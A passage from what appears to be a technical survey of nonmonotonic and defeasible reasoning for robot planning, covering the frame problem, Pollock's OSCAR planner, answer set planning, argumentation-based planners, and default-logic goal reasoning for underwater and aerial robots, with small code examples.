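The murder mystery needs more care because the result depends on how the programmer encodes the observation that Fred is dead at the end. The program lets the solver choose whether the gun was loaded at the start. If the observation is written as a constraint, the solver discards every answer set in which Fred is alive at the end, leaving only the one with a loaded gun. If it is written as a plain fact, it blocks the inertia rule, and the solver also returns an answer set in which the gun was unloaded and Fred died while nothing was happening.

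For the missing trolley, a constraint leaves no answer set, because no rule explains how the trolley could have gone missing. The programmer has to add an event such as "somebody takes the trolley" that may occur at any step. The solver then returns one answer set for each step at which somebody could have taken it.

### How long a fact can be expected to last

The inertia rule does not account for elapsed time. A robot that saw a book on a table three weeks ago presumes the book is still there as firmly as if it had looked a minute ago. Hanks and McDermott remarked that if several years passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

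Pollock makes persistence depend on time. He considers a robot that must press one of two buttons depending on which of two meters shows the higher reading, but can look at only one meter at a time. When it turns to the second meter, it needs a reason to believe that the first still shows the same value. He calls this inference *temporal projection*, in which believing that something holds at one time is a defeasible reason to believe that it holds later.

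He argues that a robot cannot learn this principle from experience. To find out whether colours last, it would have to examine the same object twice, but it recognizes the object partly by its colour. The robot therefore needs a built-in presumption that perceptible properties tend to last. Experience can then show which properties last longer than others.

The presumption weakens with time. Suppose a property that holds now has probability ρ of holding one time unit later. Pollock calculates that the probability of its holding after n units is

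½ + ½(2ρ − 1)ⁿ

With ρ = 0.9 and n = 2, this gives 0.82, the sum of a 0.81 probability that the property holds throughout and a 0.01 probability that it is lost and comes back. On his scale, which runs from 0 for an even chance to 1 for certainty, the strength of the presumption is (2ρ − 1)ⁿ. He set ρ to 0.999, which he says is arbitrary. The strength is then 0.96 after 20 units, 0.5 after about 346, and 0.14 after 1,000.

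If the presumption that a property persists weakens over time, a robot can prefer recent observations. In one run of OSCAR, an object looks red at time 1 and blue at time 30, and OSCAR must infer its colour at time 50. By then, the presumption that it is red has a strength of 0.90 and the presumption that it is blue has a strength of 0.96, so OSCAR believes that the object is blue. Without the weakening, the two presumptions would defeat each other.

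As time passes, the probability given by the formula settles at one half. That is reasonable for a door, which can only be open or closed, but much too high for a book that could be in any of forty rooms. In Pollock's account, a known rate of change defeats the built-in presumption, so a robot that has kept records of how long books stay on tables can use those figures instead.

Some statements should not persist. If the book was in the library at nine, then "the book is in the library or the lift is broken" was also true at nine. At ten the robot sees that the book has gone. If the "or" statement persisted, the robot would conclude that the lift is broken. Pollock restricts temporal projection to suitable statements, but admits he has no theory of which ones are suitable. His program accepts simple statements, combinations of them with "and", and the negations of properties that have only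 one opposite, such as "dead" and "alive".

To solve the shooting problem, Pollock added an undercutting defeater, a reason that attacks the link between a premise and its conclusion. If an event is enough to end a property under the conditions at the time, it undercuts the presumption that the property will last. Shooting a loaded gun undercuts the presumption that Fred stays alive, but nothing undercuts the presumption that the gun stays loaded, so Fred dies. No such causal connection links the trolley's presence at ten to its presence at eleven, so the two presumptions defeat each other and the robot draws no conclusion about the time.

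OSCAR also handled a longer story in which someone resuscitates the victim after the shot, and concluded that he was alive at the end.

### What robot planners use, and what remains hard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. Most symbolic AI programs use some variant of the STRIPS convention, while planners that use answer set programming rely on the inertia rule. *REBA* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies this rule to robots that find and move objects in an office building.

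Their system also handles indirect effects, with the state constraint that an object in the robot's hand is wherever the robot is. Suppose the robot carries the textbook from the library to the seminar room:

1. The rule for moving puts the robot in the seminar room.
2. By inertia, the book is still in its hand.
3. By the state constraint, the book is in the seminar room.
4. A fluent has only one value at a time, so the book is not in the library.
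5. This blocks the inertia rule that would have kept the book in the library.

A similar rule, that things in a container are wherever the container is, would let the robot infer the spoon's location, provided it knows the spoon is in the tea-cup.

Some fluents must not obey inertia. Sridharan and colleagues define whether a robot can observe an object's location by whether the two are in the same place. If this fluent persisted by default, a robot that left the library would presume it could still see the shelves. In their language, *basic* fluents obey inertia, while the program recomputes *defined* fluents at every step.

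REBA addresses the qualification problem with executability conditions, such as the rule that a robot cannot move to a place where it already is. The planner presumes that an action is possible unless one of these conditions rules it out, but somebody still has to think of each condition. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith suggested using general constraints instead. The program first computes the result of the action, and treats the action as impossible only if the result violates a constraint. For example, the constraint that two books cannot occupy the same spot on a shelf prevents the robot from putting a book where another one stands, without a separate condition for shelving.

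A constraint alone does not determine whether an action is impossible or has a side effect. If the book must be where the robot is, and both are in the library, then moving the robot to the seminar room could be impossible, or it could move the book too. Somebody has to tell the program which constraints prevent actions and which produce side effects.

The presumption that actions succeed must also take precedence over inertia. Otherwise, as Baker and Ginsberg point out, a program could avoid every change by assuming that every action fails.

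Pollock allows for unknown obstacles without listing them. A robot can learn that pressing the lift button, together with whatever other conditions normally hold, brings the lift, without needing a list of those conditions. If the lift doesn't come, that defeats the prediction.

Changes are still difficult to handle when the program doesn't represent their causes. In a busy building, other people move most of the things a robot cares about, and the inertia rule misses these changes unless the programmer adds people's actions as possible events. Each added event multiplies the number of histories the solver has to consider. Inertia also affects conclusions about the past when an observation doesn't match what was expected. If a book is missing and the program includes no action that moved it, the solver infers that the book was never there, which may be wrong.

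Continuous change also requires the programmer to choose the right fluents. A trolley rolling down a corridor changes its position at every moment, so inertia must apply to its velocity instead. When Pollock tried this on two billiard balls, OSCAR could predict where they would be after a collision, but he had to direct it to check for the possible collision. He noted that spotting collisions is hard even for people when a hundred balls are rolling.

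Philosophers have raised a broader question, known as the epistemological frame problem. An action may affect any of a robot's beliefs, and the robot has to decide which ones to reconsider. Removing a cup from a cupboard matters to a robot making tea because it can now fill the cup, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard because it can now wipe the shelf. A programmer can write down what is relevant to each task, but the robot still has to recognize which situation it is in. Jerry Fodor compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

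## Finding a plan that rests on presumptions

Once a planner can predict what each action changes, it has to choose the actions and order them. Presumptions make this harder, because a step the planner adds for one purpose can invalidate a presumption it made for another.

The textbook task shows the difficulty if the robot also has to save electricity. It must bring the textbook to the person in the seminar room and leave the library lights off, which it can do from anywhere over the building's network. The robot starts in the seminar room with the library lights on, and it presumes that the book is on its shelf. It must see the book to pick it up, so the library lights must be on or the blinds up. If the blinds are down and the robot switches off the lights too early, it won't be able to see the book when it reaches the shelf.

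### Answer set planning

In answer set planning, the programmer describes the start, the actions and the goal in one program, and each answer set contains a plan. This program looks for a plan with four steps:

```
#const n=4.
step(0..n-1).
holds(lights,0).
holds(on_shelf,0)  :- not -holds(on_shelf,0).
holds(blinds_up,0) :- not -holds(blinds_up,0).

1 {do(go,T); do(pick,T); do(back,T); do(off,T)} 1 :- step(T).

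holds(in_library,T+1)  :- do(go,T).
-holds(in_library,T+1) :- do(back,T).
holds(has_book,T+1)    :- do(pick,T).
-holds(on_shelf,T+1)   :- do(pick,T).
-holds(lights,T+1)     :- do(off,T).
holds(F,T+1) :- step(T), holds(F,T), not -holds(F,T+1).
bright(T) :- holds(lights,T).
bright(T) :- holds(blinds_up,T).

:- do(pick,T), not holds(in_library,T).
:- do(pick,T), not holds(on_shelf,T).
:- do(pick,T), not bright(T).
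:- not holds(has_book,n).
:- holds(in_library,n).
:- holds(lights,n).
```

The program has no record that the book is off its shelf or that the blinds are down, so by default it presumes that at the start the book is on its shelf and the blinds are up. The rule with the braces then makes the solver choose exactly one action for each step, which allows 4⁴, or 256, sequences. The next rules derive what each action changes, and the inertia rule carries everything else over to the following step. The constraints at the end discard every answer set in which the robot picks up the book in the wrong room, from an empty shelf or in the dark, and every one in which it does not reach the goal.

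Four plans remain. In each, the robot walks to the library, picks up the book and walks back, and the plans differ only in when it switches off the lights. Programmers usually have the solver try one step, then two, and so on, so the first plan it finds is as short as possible. Here it finds no plan with one, two or three steps.

If the caretaker reports that the blinds are down, the robot adds the fact `-holds(blinds_up,0)`, which blocks the default. The solver then discards the two plans that switch off the lights before the robot has the book. The rest of the program stays the same.

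A programmer might prefer to replace the default with a rule that lets the solver choose whether the blinds are up or down. The solver then returns six answer sets, four with the blinds up and two with them down. These include the plan that starts by switching off the lights, because the solver can choose a start that suits the plan. Conflicting default rules have the same effect if they leave more than one answer set. To guard against plans that work only from a favourable start, the program can fix a candidate plan's actions and have the solver search for a permitted start from which the plan fails. If the solver finds none, the plan works from every permitted start. Only the two plans that leave the lights on until the robot has the book pass this test.

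Several groups have run answer set planners on robots. KeJia, a service robot from Xiaoping Chen's group at the University of Science and Technology of China, translates spoken requests into a form an answer set solver can use for planning. Its team won RoboCup's household robot league in 2014, though the win depended on the robot's speech recognition, navigation and arm as much as on its planner.

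Esra Erdem, Erdi Aker and Volkan Patoglu used answer set programming in 2012 to plan for a team of robots that tidy a house. Their program took common sense about household objects from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday knowledge, and called geometric software to check whether a robot could make a planned movement. The plans rest on the presumptions that no unknown object is in the way and that one robot can lift whatever it has to carry. If a robot bumps into something or cannot lift its load, the system plans again, sometimes with a second robot to help.

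Piyush Khandelwal and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin (2014) ran such a planner on a mobile robot in a university building. The robot could ask people for information it lacked, and it learned from experience how long each route took, so the solver could choose the quickest plan rather than the one with the fewest steps. Björn Schäpers and colleagues (2018) planned for a team of simulated factory logistics robots under a time limit, and reported better game results with less computing than earlier systems. Hanheide's robot Dora and Sridharan's REBA robots also plan with presumptions, but combine them with probabilities.

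The main practical limit is the number of objects. Having many objects made Lin and colleagues' household planner slow until it could start from a language model's draft.

### Pollock's planner

An answer set planner can compute the state after every step because the programmer has listed what each action does. Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, asked how an agent should plan if it has to work out the effects of its actions by reasoning. His planner, which runs on the OSCAR reasoner, works backwards. It looks for an action that would achieve the goal under some condition, makes that condition a new goal, and continues until it reaches conditions that already hold. On the library task it would proceed like this:

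1. The goal has two parts, so the planner makes a separate plan for each.
2. For the book, it works back from the walk to the seminar room to picking up the book and then to the walk to the library. Picking up the book also requires that the book is on its shelf and that the library is bright, and both already hold at the start.
3. For the lights, one step is enough.
4. It merges the two plans without fixing when the robot switches off the lights, and presumes that the merged plan will achieve both parts of the goal.
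5. It then looks for interference. The plan includes *causal links*, which record where each condition comes from and which step uses it. One link runs from the start to picking up the book, and its condition is that the library is bright. The planner knows that switching off the lights darkens the library if the blinds are down, so it tries to find out whether they are.
6. If it learns that they are down, it withdraws the conclusion that the merged plan will work.
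7. It repairs the plan by requiring the robot to switch off the lights only after picking up the book. If the robot can operate the blinds, the planner could instead add a step that raises them first, a repair called *confrontation*. It presumes that the repaired plan will work and goes back to step 5.

If the planner has found no interference by the time the robot has to leave, the robot leaves.

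Conventional planners instead check for interference before merging plans. Pollock argues that an agent that reasons about effects cannot always finish this check. If switching off the lights darkens the library, a systematic search will eventually derive this. Otherwise the search may run forever, as OSCAR's search for defeaters can, and the planner would never produce the merged plan.

He also proves that no other search method avoids the problem. Suppose a program can list all the true statements about what actions do, but no program can decide for every such statement whether it is true. Then no program can list every pair of a problem and a plan that solves it without also listing some wrong pairs. Any planner in that position must miss some good plans or propose some bad ones, and Pollock chooses to propose plans and withdraw the bad ones later.

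The argument depends on the planner having no finite table of effects. For a robot with four actions and a fixed list of effects, the check always finishes. Pollock accepts this for domains in which people can prepare all the relevant information, but he objects that they then do much of the planning themselves, because which effects matter depends on the problem. In *Planning Agents*, he gives the example of feeding his cat. The meal makes the cat slightly heavier, which nobody would normally list as an effect, but it matters if the cat is balanced on a board that is about to give way.

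Pollock modelled his plans on those of UCPOP, an algorithmic planner that J. Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld published in 1992. Both planners work backwards from the goal, leave the order of steps open where they can, and repair plans by reordering or confrontation. They differ in when they deal with interference. UCPOP acts on every *threat*, meaning every step that could destroy a needed condition in some circumstances, even if those circumstances don't arise in the plan. In the library, switching off the lights can darken the room, so UCPOP would deal with that threat immediately, even with the blinds up. If it did so by fixing the order of the steps, it could create needless difficulties for steps it adds later. Pollock's planner reorders the steps only after establishing that the blinds are down. The advantage is small, because UCPOP can also settle a harmless threat by confrontation,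 which requires no extra step when the blinds are already up and, according to Pollock, takes no more work than his own search.

Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, printed the program's reasoning on several small problems. In one, a paycheck is in a briefcase at home, and the goal is to have the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home. The program first adopted the plan of taking the briefcase to the office. It then inferred that the paycheck would go too, retracted the plan, and adopted a second one that first removes the paycheck. It retracted this plan as well, because carrying a briefcase with a paycheck in it moves the paycheck. Finally, it inferred that the paycheck would no longer be in the briefcase, which defeated the objection, and it adopted the second plan again.

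The method works in this example, but acting before it finishes is risky. Someone who had to leave while the first plan stood would have taken the paycheck to the office, and someone who had to leave during the second retraction would have had no plan, although the program had already found a good one.

The order in which the program reasons therefore matters. OSCAR normally gives the search for defeaters a low priority. On a puzzle about stacking blocks, this would have kept it from ever finding the right plan. There are infinitely many plans for any stack, since a plan can first move a block and put it back, so the program would have kept producing longer versions of a faulty plan without looking for the fault. Pollock fixed this by giving further plans a lower priority than the search for defeaters as soon as one undefeated plan exists. He also stopped the program from repairing the same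 faults in every possible order, which could produce 5!, or 120, partly repaired plans from a plan with five faults, where five are enough.

In *Planning Agents*, Pollock described his planner as "roughly an order of magnitude slower" than UCPOP. He expected the gap to stay proportionate on larger problems, and he called the planner a proof of concept. It could not make conditional plans, such as taking one route unless there is traffic, and it used no probabilities or costs. The printed problems come with a short list of facts and effects, so UCPOP could handle them too. They show that the planner can find and repair interference by defeasible reasoning, but they don't test it in the open-ended situations that Pollock built it for.

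### Planning with arguments

In the library, whether the robot can see the book may itself be a matter of argument. A DeLP program could contain these rules:

```
on_shelf  -< textbook.
visible   -< on_shelf.
~visible  -< on_shelf, lights_off.
visible   -< on_shelf, lights_off, blinds_up.
```

No action makes the book visible, so a planner that needs this condition has to support it with an argument: the book is a textbook, so it is on its shelf, so the robot can see it. Nothing defeats this argument at the start, but switching off the lights adds the fact `lights_off`, and the third rule then yields a more specific argument that the robot can't see the book.

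A planner that works backwards can easily miss this. It chooses the last step first, so each step it adds must not spoil anything a later step needs. The usual precaution is to refuse any earlier action that would make a later step's precondition false. Simari, García and Capobianco showed in *Actions, Planning and Defeasible Reasoning* that this is not enough if preconditions depend on arguments. Switching off the lights enables a defeater for "visible" without directly making it false. An action can also remove a fact that the argument uses, as when the robot infers from a catalogue entry that the book is on its shelf and an earlier step deletes the entry. Or it can remove the argument's defence against a defeater. If the lights are off and the blinds are up, the fourth rule defends the claim that the book is visible, and lowering the blinds removes that defence.

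Simari and colleagues therefore protect the whole warrant, meaning all the facts used by the argument and its defenders, and also check that no new defeater appears. A planner that searches forwards from the start can skip this because it recomputes which arguments survive after each action. An answer set planner can skip it too, because it derives the state at every step. However, a forward planner may have to consider many actions that are irrelevant to the goal.

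Diego García, Alejandro García and Simari built arguments into a partial-order planner in 2008 and called the result DeLP-POP. Pardo, Pajares and colleagues (2011), in *Multiagent Argumentation for Cooperative Planning in DeLP-POP*, describe how it detects interference. For each step that relies on an argument, the planner collects the facts that could hold just before the step in some order that the plan allows. For picking up the book, these include `lights_off`, because the robot might switch off the lights first. The planner then checks whether these facts would let anyone build an argument that defeats the supporting one. If so, it has three possible repairs:

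| Repair | What the planner does | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Orders the troublesome action later | Switch off the lights after picking up the book |
| Defeat | Adds an argument against the attacking one | Point out that the blinds are up, if they are |
| Disable | Adds an action that removes a fact the attack needs | Switch the lights on again before picking up the book |

The third repair would undo half of the goal here, so the robot would have to switch off the lights a second time, while delaying requires no extra action. The planner also handles the more familiar cases in which one action undoes the result of another or removes a fact that an argument uses.

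The same method covers actions that may fail. The programmer gives such an action one certain effect, that the robot has carried it out, and writes the intended effects as defeasible rules. For example, a robot that has sent the "off" command has a reason to believe that the lights are off, and a report of a network fault would be a reason to doubt it. The programmer can add exceptions later without editing the action.

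### Several planners arguing

In the multi-agent version, several programs, called agents, share a goal but have different knowledge and abilities, and they build a plan together. They take turns proposing next steps and objecting to each other's proposals, and each learns the facts and rules that the others mention. Pardo and colleagues proved that, once no agent has anything to add, each detects the same threats as a central planner with all their knowledge would. They also proved that the agents find a solution whenever one exists, and that it is optimal among those available to them. The proofs assume that the agents' initial facts never contradict one another, so disagreements can arise only from their defeasible rules.

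In *Defeasible Argumentation for Multi-Agent Planning in Ambient Intelligence Applications*, Pajares Ferrando and Onaindia (2012) implemented a version called DeLP-MAPOP and tested it on a health-care scenario with no robot. A patient at home shows signs of a heart attack, and software agents that control the telephone, the patient's devices and the ambulances must arrange help. One agent might propose an ambulance from a particular hospital. A second objects that the hospital is far away and traffic is heavy, and a third replies that the route has a carpool lane.

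An experiment compared this planner with one that plans in the same way but without arguments. The problems came in three sizes (8 actions with 50 defeasible rules, 16 with 100, and 24 with 150), and teams had one to five agents. The reported values are medians over 20 runs.

- The planner with arguments was always slower. Larger teams exchanged more messages and took longer, although they needed fewer rounds of discussion because more objections came up in each round.
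- Its plans had as many actions as the other planner's or fewer, because an argument can show that a condition already holds. An agent that knows an ambulance is already at the patient's home makes it unnecessary to send one.
- None of its plans contained an action that the agents expected to fail. Without arguments, up to 50 percent of the plans did.

The zero in the last result is what the planner should produce if it works correctly, because it discards proposals whose arguments the agents have defeated. The 50 percent is more informative, since it shows how often a planner that ignores objections chose a step that some agent had reason to doubt. Both figures use the agents' own beliefs as the standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experiment does not show how many of the doubtful or approved actions would have failed.

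Teze, Godo and Simari (2022), in *An Approach to Improve Argumentation-Based Epistemic Planning with Contextual Preferences*, extended this line of planners so that the ranking of rules can change from one step to the next. For example, a user can have the planner rank conflicting rules by price in expensive places and by trust elsewhere. They say they aim for better plans rather than greater speed.

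### What the finished plan guarantees

All three methods guarantee something only relative to the rules and facts they have. If nobody has written that a dark library makes the book hard to see, each of them may send the robot to a dark shelf. Beyond that, their guarantees differ:

| Method | What holds when the planner delivers a plan | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer set planning | The plan reaches the goal in the answer set that contains it, and no shorter plan exists | The plan may fail in other answer sets |
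| Pollock's planner | The program has found no interference so far | More reasoning might reveal some |
| DeLP-POP | No argument from the known facts, the rules and the plan's own steps defeats the support for any step | The ranking of arguments may be a poor guide to the truth |

Pollock proved the stronger result that, if OSCAR searches systematically, every plan that would survive all possible reasoning is correct, given the facts and effects that would also survive it. With such a search, the planner can also find such a plan whenever a correct one exists. A robot has to act long before all possible reasoning is done, so the theorem doesn't cover the plan it carries out. But it does imply that any mistake in that plan must come from too little reasoning time or wrong information, not from the planning rules.

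DeLP-POP's guarantee depends on DeLP's notion of warrant and has the same weaknesses. In the disputed exam case, for example, a plan that goes through the corridor door would count as free of threats.

Answer set planning is most useful for a robot with a fixed list of actions and a moderate number of objects, because the solver checks every step before the robot moves and can also test the plan against other possible starting states. Pollock's reason for presuming that nothing interferes applies to robots that must work out what their actions do. DeLP-POP is worth its extra time mainly when the information comes from several sources that may contradict each other, as in the ambulance scenario.

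None of these guarantees covers what other people do in the meantime. If someone lowers the blinds while the robot is walking to the library, the answer set planner will have wrongly predicted, by inertia, that they are still up. Pollock thought it plainly false that a condition, once established, lasts until the agent itself changes it, so in his account the robot only presumes that the conditions its plan needs will last that long.

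## Choosing goals and emergency actions while the robot runs

The planners described so far receive a goal and search for a way to reach it. A robot that works for hours also has to decide whether to keep that goal. If its battery is nearly empty on the way to the library, it should recharge first and fetch the textbook afterwards. Robotics researchers call this *goal reasoning*. Default rules fit goal reasoning well because a robot normally carries on with its mission and should depart from it only in particular circumstances, which a programmer can write as exceptions.

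*Autonomous Decision-Making with Incomplete Information and Safety Rules based on Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Vilchis-Medina, Godary-Déjean and Lesire, 2021) applies Reiter's default logic to an underwater robot that films fish. Marine biologists give the robot *transects*, straight lines it must follow while filming. The robot may lose track of its position, run short of energy or lose a sensor, and a program must then decide whether the robot continues, goes home or stops.

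### One decision per second

All the defaults in the program are normal, so there is always at least one extension to act on. Once a second, the program goes through this cycle:

1. It collects observations from the robot's sensors and control software, such as the robot's position and the state of each sensor, and adds them to the facts.
2. It computes an extension from the facts and rules.
3. If the extension contains a statement of the form dosafe(a), the robot performs action a immediately, and the program skips the remaining steps.
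4. Otherwise, the program separates the goal from the description of the current state and passes both to FF, a widely used general-purpose planner. FF returns a sequence of actions. If there is no goal, the mission is over.
5. The program adds the first action of the plan to the facts and computes a second extension. The robot performs the action that this extension approves, which is normally the planned one.

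FF needs no safety rules of its own, because step 5 checks its proposal before the robot moves.

### The defaults and their exceptions

The first default is that the robot knows its position well enough. GPS works only at the surface, and under water the robot relies on an acoustic positioning signal called USBL. If it has never received either signal, it cannot know where it is:

true : localized / localized

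¬usbl_was_captured ∧ ¬gps_was_captured → ¬localized

The second line is an ordinary logical formula that belongs to the facts, so it blocks the default whenever its conditions hold. The rules for choosing a goal have the same form. The robot normally aims to complete the transect from point pA to point pB, but not if it is poorly localized:

true : goal(transect_done(pA, pB)) / goal(transect_done(pA, pB))

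¬localized → ¬goal(transect_done(X, Y))

Another default covers the safety sensors, which detect problems such as a leak or rising temperature. If one of them fails, the robot shuts down:

safety_sensor_failure(X) : dosafe(shut_down) / dosafe(shut_down)

This one rule covers every safety sensor. Making the robot surface when one particular sensor fails takes two more formulas, one that rules out shutting down and one that calls for surfacing.

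The last pair belongs to step 5. The robot normally performs the planned action, but returns to the boat if it has too little energy for it:

next_action(a) : dosafe(a) / dosafe(a)

next_action(X) ∧ ¬enough_energy(X) → dosafe(go_boat)

This formula alone does not block the default. Suppose the next action is a transect and the energy is insufficient. The formula adds "go to the boat", but nothing contradicts "perform the transect", so the default adds that too and the extension contains both actions. The engineers also need a formula that rules out the planned action, as in the sensor example, or a general statement that the robot performs only one action at a time.

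### Losing its position during the second transect

In the simulated run that the paper describes, the mission has two transects. The robot moves to the first starting point, dives, switches on its camera, films the first transect and moves to the start of the second. During the second transect, the precision of its position estimate falls below a threshold. The localization formula above does not cover this case if the robot received a positioning signal earlier. In a 2023 talk with the same title, Vilchis-Medina, Lesire-Cabaniols and Godary-Dejean showed the exception that does:

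low_loc_precision → ¬localized

The program derives from the new observation that the robot is not localized, which blocks the first default. It then derives that no transect is a goal, which blocks the second. The program cancels the transect, and the robot goes straight to its home point. No rule has to cover losing precision halfway through a transect, because two separate exceptions together produce this response.

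The program derives everything afresh each second, so it also needs no procedure for retracting beliefs. But if the precision kept crossing the threshold, the robot could switch between filming and going home from one second to the next, unless a rule recorded that it had given up the transect.

The complete theory has 44 rules, made up of 17 defaults and 27 exceptions, and most of them come from a fault analysis of the robot. During the run, default reasoning and planning together took less than 0.1 second of each one-second cycle. Vilchis-Medina and colleagues then enlarged the problem in two ways:

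| Test | Positions | Transects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More positions | Up to 32 | 2 | FF took longer, and the time for default reasoning stayed constant |
| More goals | 16 | 2 to 10 | The number of inferences grew linearly, and computing times hardly changed |

The default reasoning did not slow down with more positions because the rules refer only to the positions that matter to the mission. Neither test added rules, although engineers will add them as they discover more faults. The paper doesn't name the computer that ran the simulations, so the times could be longer on the robot's small Intel Atom processor.

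### What the simulations leave open

All these results come from simulation. The mission with two transects matches a real experiment that the biologists had specified, but the paper reports no trial at sea and no comparison with another system. It argues for defaults on the grounds that they keep the rule set small, but it does not count the rules that an ordinary program of if-then statements would need. It rejects answer set programming partly because of difficulties in choosing between answer sets by a user's criteria, although Khandelwal's office robot was already using its solver to pick the quickest plan in 2014.

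Later work has not filled these gaps. The 2023 talk presented the same 44 rules and a second simulated run, which ends with the robot shutting down. An online bibliography, *José Luis Vilchis Medina*, lists no further robot papers by the first author up to 2025. His newer work is about similarity in databases.

The robot's safety depends on whether the engineers have thought of every exception, but missing exceptions have different effects. If nobody writes an exception for a particular safety sensor, the robot shuts down when that sensor fails, which is cautious but may be unnecessary, whereas if nobody writes one for a dangerous planned action, the robot performs the action. This can easily happen with the energy rule, because the talk defines enough_energy(X) as enough energy to perform X, with no reserve for the trip home. A robot with just enough energy for its second transect would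 therefore start it, and might not be able to get back to the boat.

Exceptions can also contradict one another, because the program treats them as certain. In the talk's program, a collision always requires a shutdown. If the collision also broke the one sensor whose failure rules out a shutdown, the facts would be inconsistent. In default logic, an inconsistent set of facts has a single extension that contains every statement, including every emergency action.

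The talk gives two versions of one exception. If the robot is not localized and its next action is a transect, the logical formula only forbids the transect, while the corresponding line of the program shuts the robot down. The difference matters because, in the talk's outline of the cycle, the program marks the mission as finished if the second extension approves no action, so an exception that forbids an action should also name a replacement.

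### When the rules leave several options

The underwater robot's engineers wrote most of their exceptions as strict formulas, which leaves few competing extensions. Researchers working on a motorized model glider had earlier written both sides of a conflict as defaults and left the choice between them for afterwards. *Autonomous Aerial Vehicle Based on Non-Monotonic Logic* (Vilchis Medina, Siegel and Doncescu, 2017) gives the example of a glider that is losing height. Under one default it looks for a thermal, a current of rising warm air, and under another it lands. A strict fact states that it cannot do both, so there are two extensions.

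The program chooses between them by comparing their scores on several weighted criteria. For each criterion, it divides the first option's score by the second's and raises the result to the power of the criterion's weight. It then multiplies the results, and the first option wins if the product is greater than 1. Suppose searching for a thermal scores 2 for safety and 4 for energy, landing scores 4 and 2, and safety has a weight of 2 and energy a weight of 1. The product is (2/4)² × (4/2) = 0.5, so the glider lands. If both weights were 1, the product would be 1 and the options would tie. The logic determines which options are consistent, and the program then chooses among them using numbers set by the programmer.

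In his thesis, *Modélisation des Systèmes Résilients en Logique Non-monotone*, Vilchis Medina (2018) built this choice into a cycle modelled on a human pilot, who looks at the horizon and the instruments, acts, and looks again. The program computes all the extensions, chooses the one that brings the glider closest to its goal, and starts again with new observations.

Computing every extension takes time. Vilchis Medina, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *An Implementation of a Non-monotonic Logic in an Embedded Computer*, ran 113 piloting rules on a small computer that draws only 0.8 watts. For a glider on the ground with its motor off, the program found five extensions:

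- One pulls back the control yoke, keeps the wings level and starts the motor, which is what take-off requires.
- One starts the motor but keeps the nose level.
- Three leave the motor off, so the glider does not move.

With different readings, the program found 13 extensions in about 1.5 seconds, longer than the underwater robot's whole cycle. The first version, with around 100 rules, needed 0.049 second of processor time on a MacBook. The 2019 paper reports no flight, and the part of the program that makes the choice was still unfinished.

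In *Modelling of Submarine Navigation by Nonmonotonic Logic*, Toulgoat, Siegel and Doncescu (2011) had also used default logic to imitate a human decision-maker. They wanted the operator of a submarine in naval simulations to react to events instead of following a script. They added time to default logic and used preferences, with simple probabilistic techniques, to choose between rules. They connected the program to a simulator from the naval company DCNS and applied it to one scenario with two opposing submarines. The program did not control a real vehicle.

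### Choosing the next task by argument

Defeasible logic programming, which compares arguments for and against a conclusion, offers another way to choose goals. Ferretti, Errecalde and colleagues, in *Defeasible Decision Making in a Robotic Environment*, used it for the Khepera 2, a miniature robot with a gripper. The robot has to carry boxes to a store in the corner of an arena. It cannot measure its battery, so it chooses one box at a time instead of planning the whole job, and it prefers boxes that are small, near the store or near itself.

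These preferences can conflict, and the program settles conflicts by specificity. In simplified notation, three of its rules are:

```
pref(X,Y)  -< smaller(X,Y).
~pref(X,Y) -< smaller(X,Y), nearer(Y,X,store).
pref(X,Y)  -< smaller(X,Y), nearer(Y,X,store), nearer(X,Y,robot).
```

The first rule makes the robot prefer box X to box Y if X is smaller. The second cancels that preference if Y is nearer the store, and the third restores it if X is nearer the robot. Each rule adds a condition to the one before, so its argument is more specific and defeats the earlier one. However, the programmer has to write out the combinations of criteria, and these three criteria took sixteen preference rules.

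In one simulated scene, two small boxes are near the robot, and one of them is also near the store. The program outputs *yes* for that box and *no* for all the others. When a second robot joins, both would go for the same box, because they have the same preferences and don't communicate. The first robot therefore runs the program with the second robot's knowledge to predict its choice, then takes the other small box. But if the second robot predicts the first robot's choice in the same way, both avoid the best box. A fixed order, in which each robot predicts only the choices of those ahead of it, would prevent this.

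Ferretti and colleagues used a strict rule to stop a robot from taking a box that it predicts another robot will choose, because they considered the other robot's choice a conclusive reason not to take the box. But the first robot only predicts that choice. If the second robot stops with an empty battery, the first will keep avoiding the box as long as it sees the second robot. With a defeasible rule, the first robot could drop the prediction when it observes that the second has stopped.

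The group also worked with physical robots. In *An Application of Defeasible Logic Programming to Decision Making*, Ferretti, Errecalde and colleagues (2007) used both real and simulated Khepera robots for cleaning tasks. In *Integrating vision-based motion planning with defeasible decision making for the Khepera robot*, Ferretti, Kiessling and colleagues (2008) combined the choice of objects with camera-guided motion planning. However, an overhead camera supplied the positions of all the boxes in the simulated scenes. Ferretti's thesis summary, *Sobre la Toma de Decisiones Usando Razonamiento Argumentativo en Agentes Autónomos* (2010), states that most tests of the method took place in a deterministic, fully observable environment. These tests therefore show how the robot weighs its preferences, but provide little evidence of how it copes with missing information.

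Ferretti also concluded that arguments alone could not implement a robot's decision policy, and added separate decision rules that use their conclusions to choose a box. Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues (2017), in *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems*, also replaced the preference rules with a single ranking of the criteria: nearness to the robot, then nearness to the store, then size. They related the resulting choices to classical decision theory, which requires an agent's preferences to be complete and free of cycles. Ferretti's summary had already claimed that a robot with complete information about its preferences chooses exactly as that theory prescribes, and left for future work decisions under uncertainty, where the robot doesn't know what its choice will lead to.

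## Withdrawing a presumption when the evidence contradicts it

The underwater robot's program never has to withdraw a belief, because it recomputes all its beliefs from the latest readings once a second. A robot that fetches textbooks can't do this, since it can't see the book for most of the task. It believes the book is in the library because it presumed so at the start and the inertia rule has carried that location forward at every step since. If it arrives and finds no book, it has to work out which part of this reasoning was wrong.

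### Reports about the start and later surprises

Suppose a librarian tells the robot, before it sets off, that the book isn't in the main library. This report concerns the same moment as the presumption, so it blocks the default, as the caretaker's report about the blinds did. The robot then moves on to its next guess.

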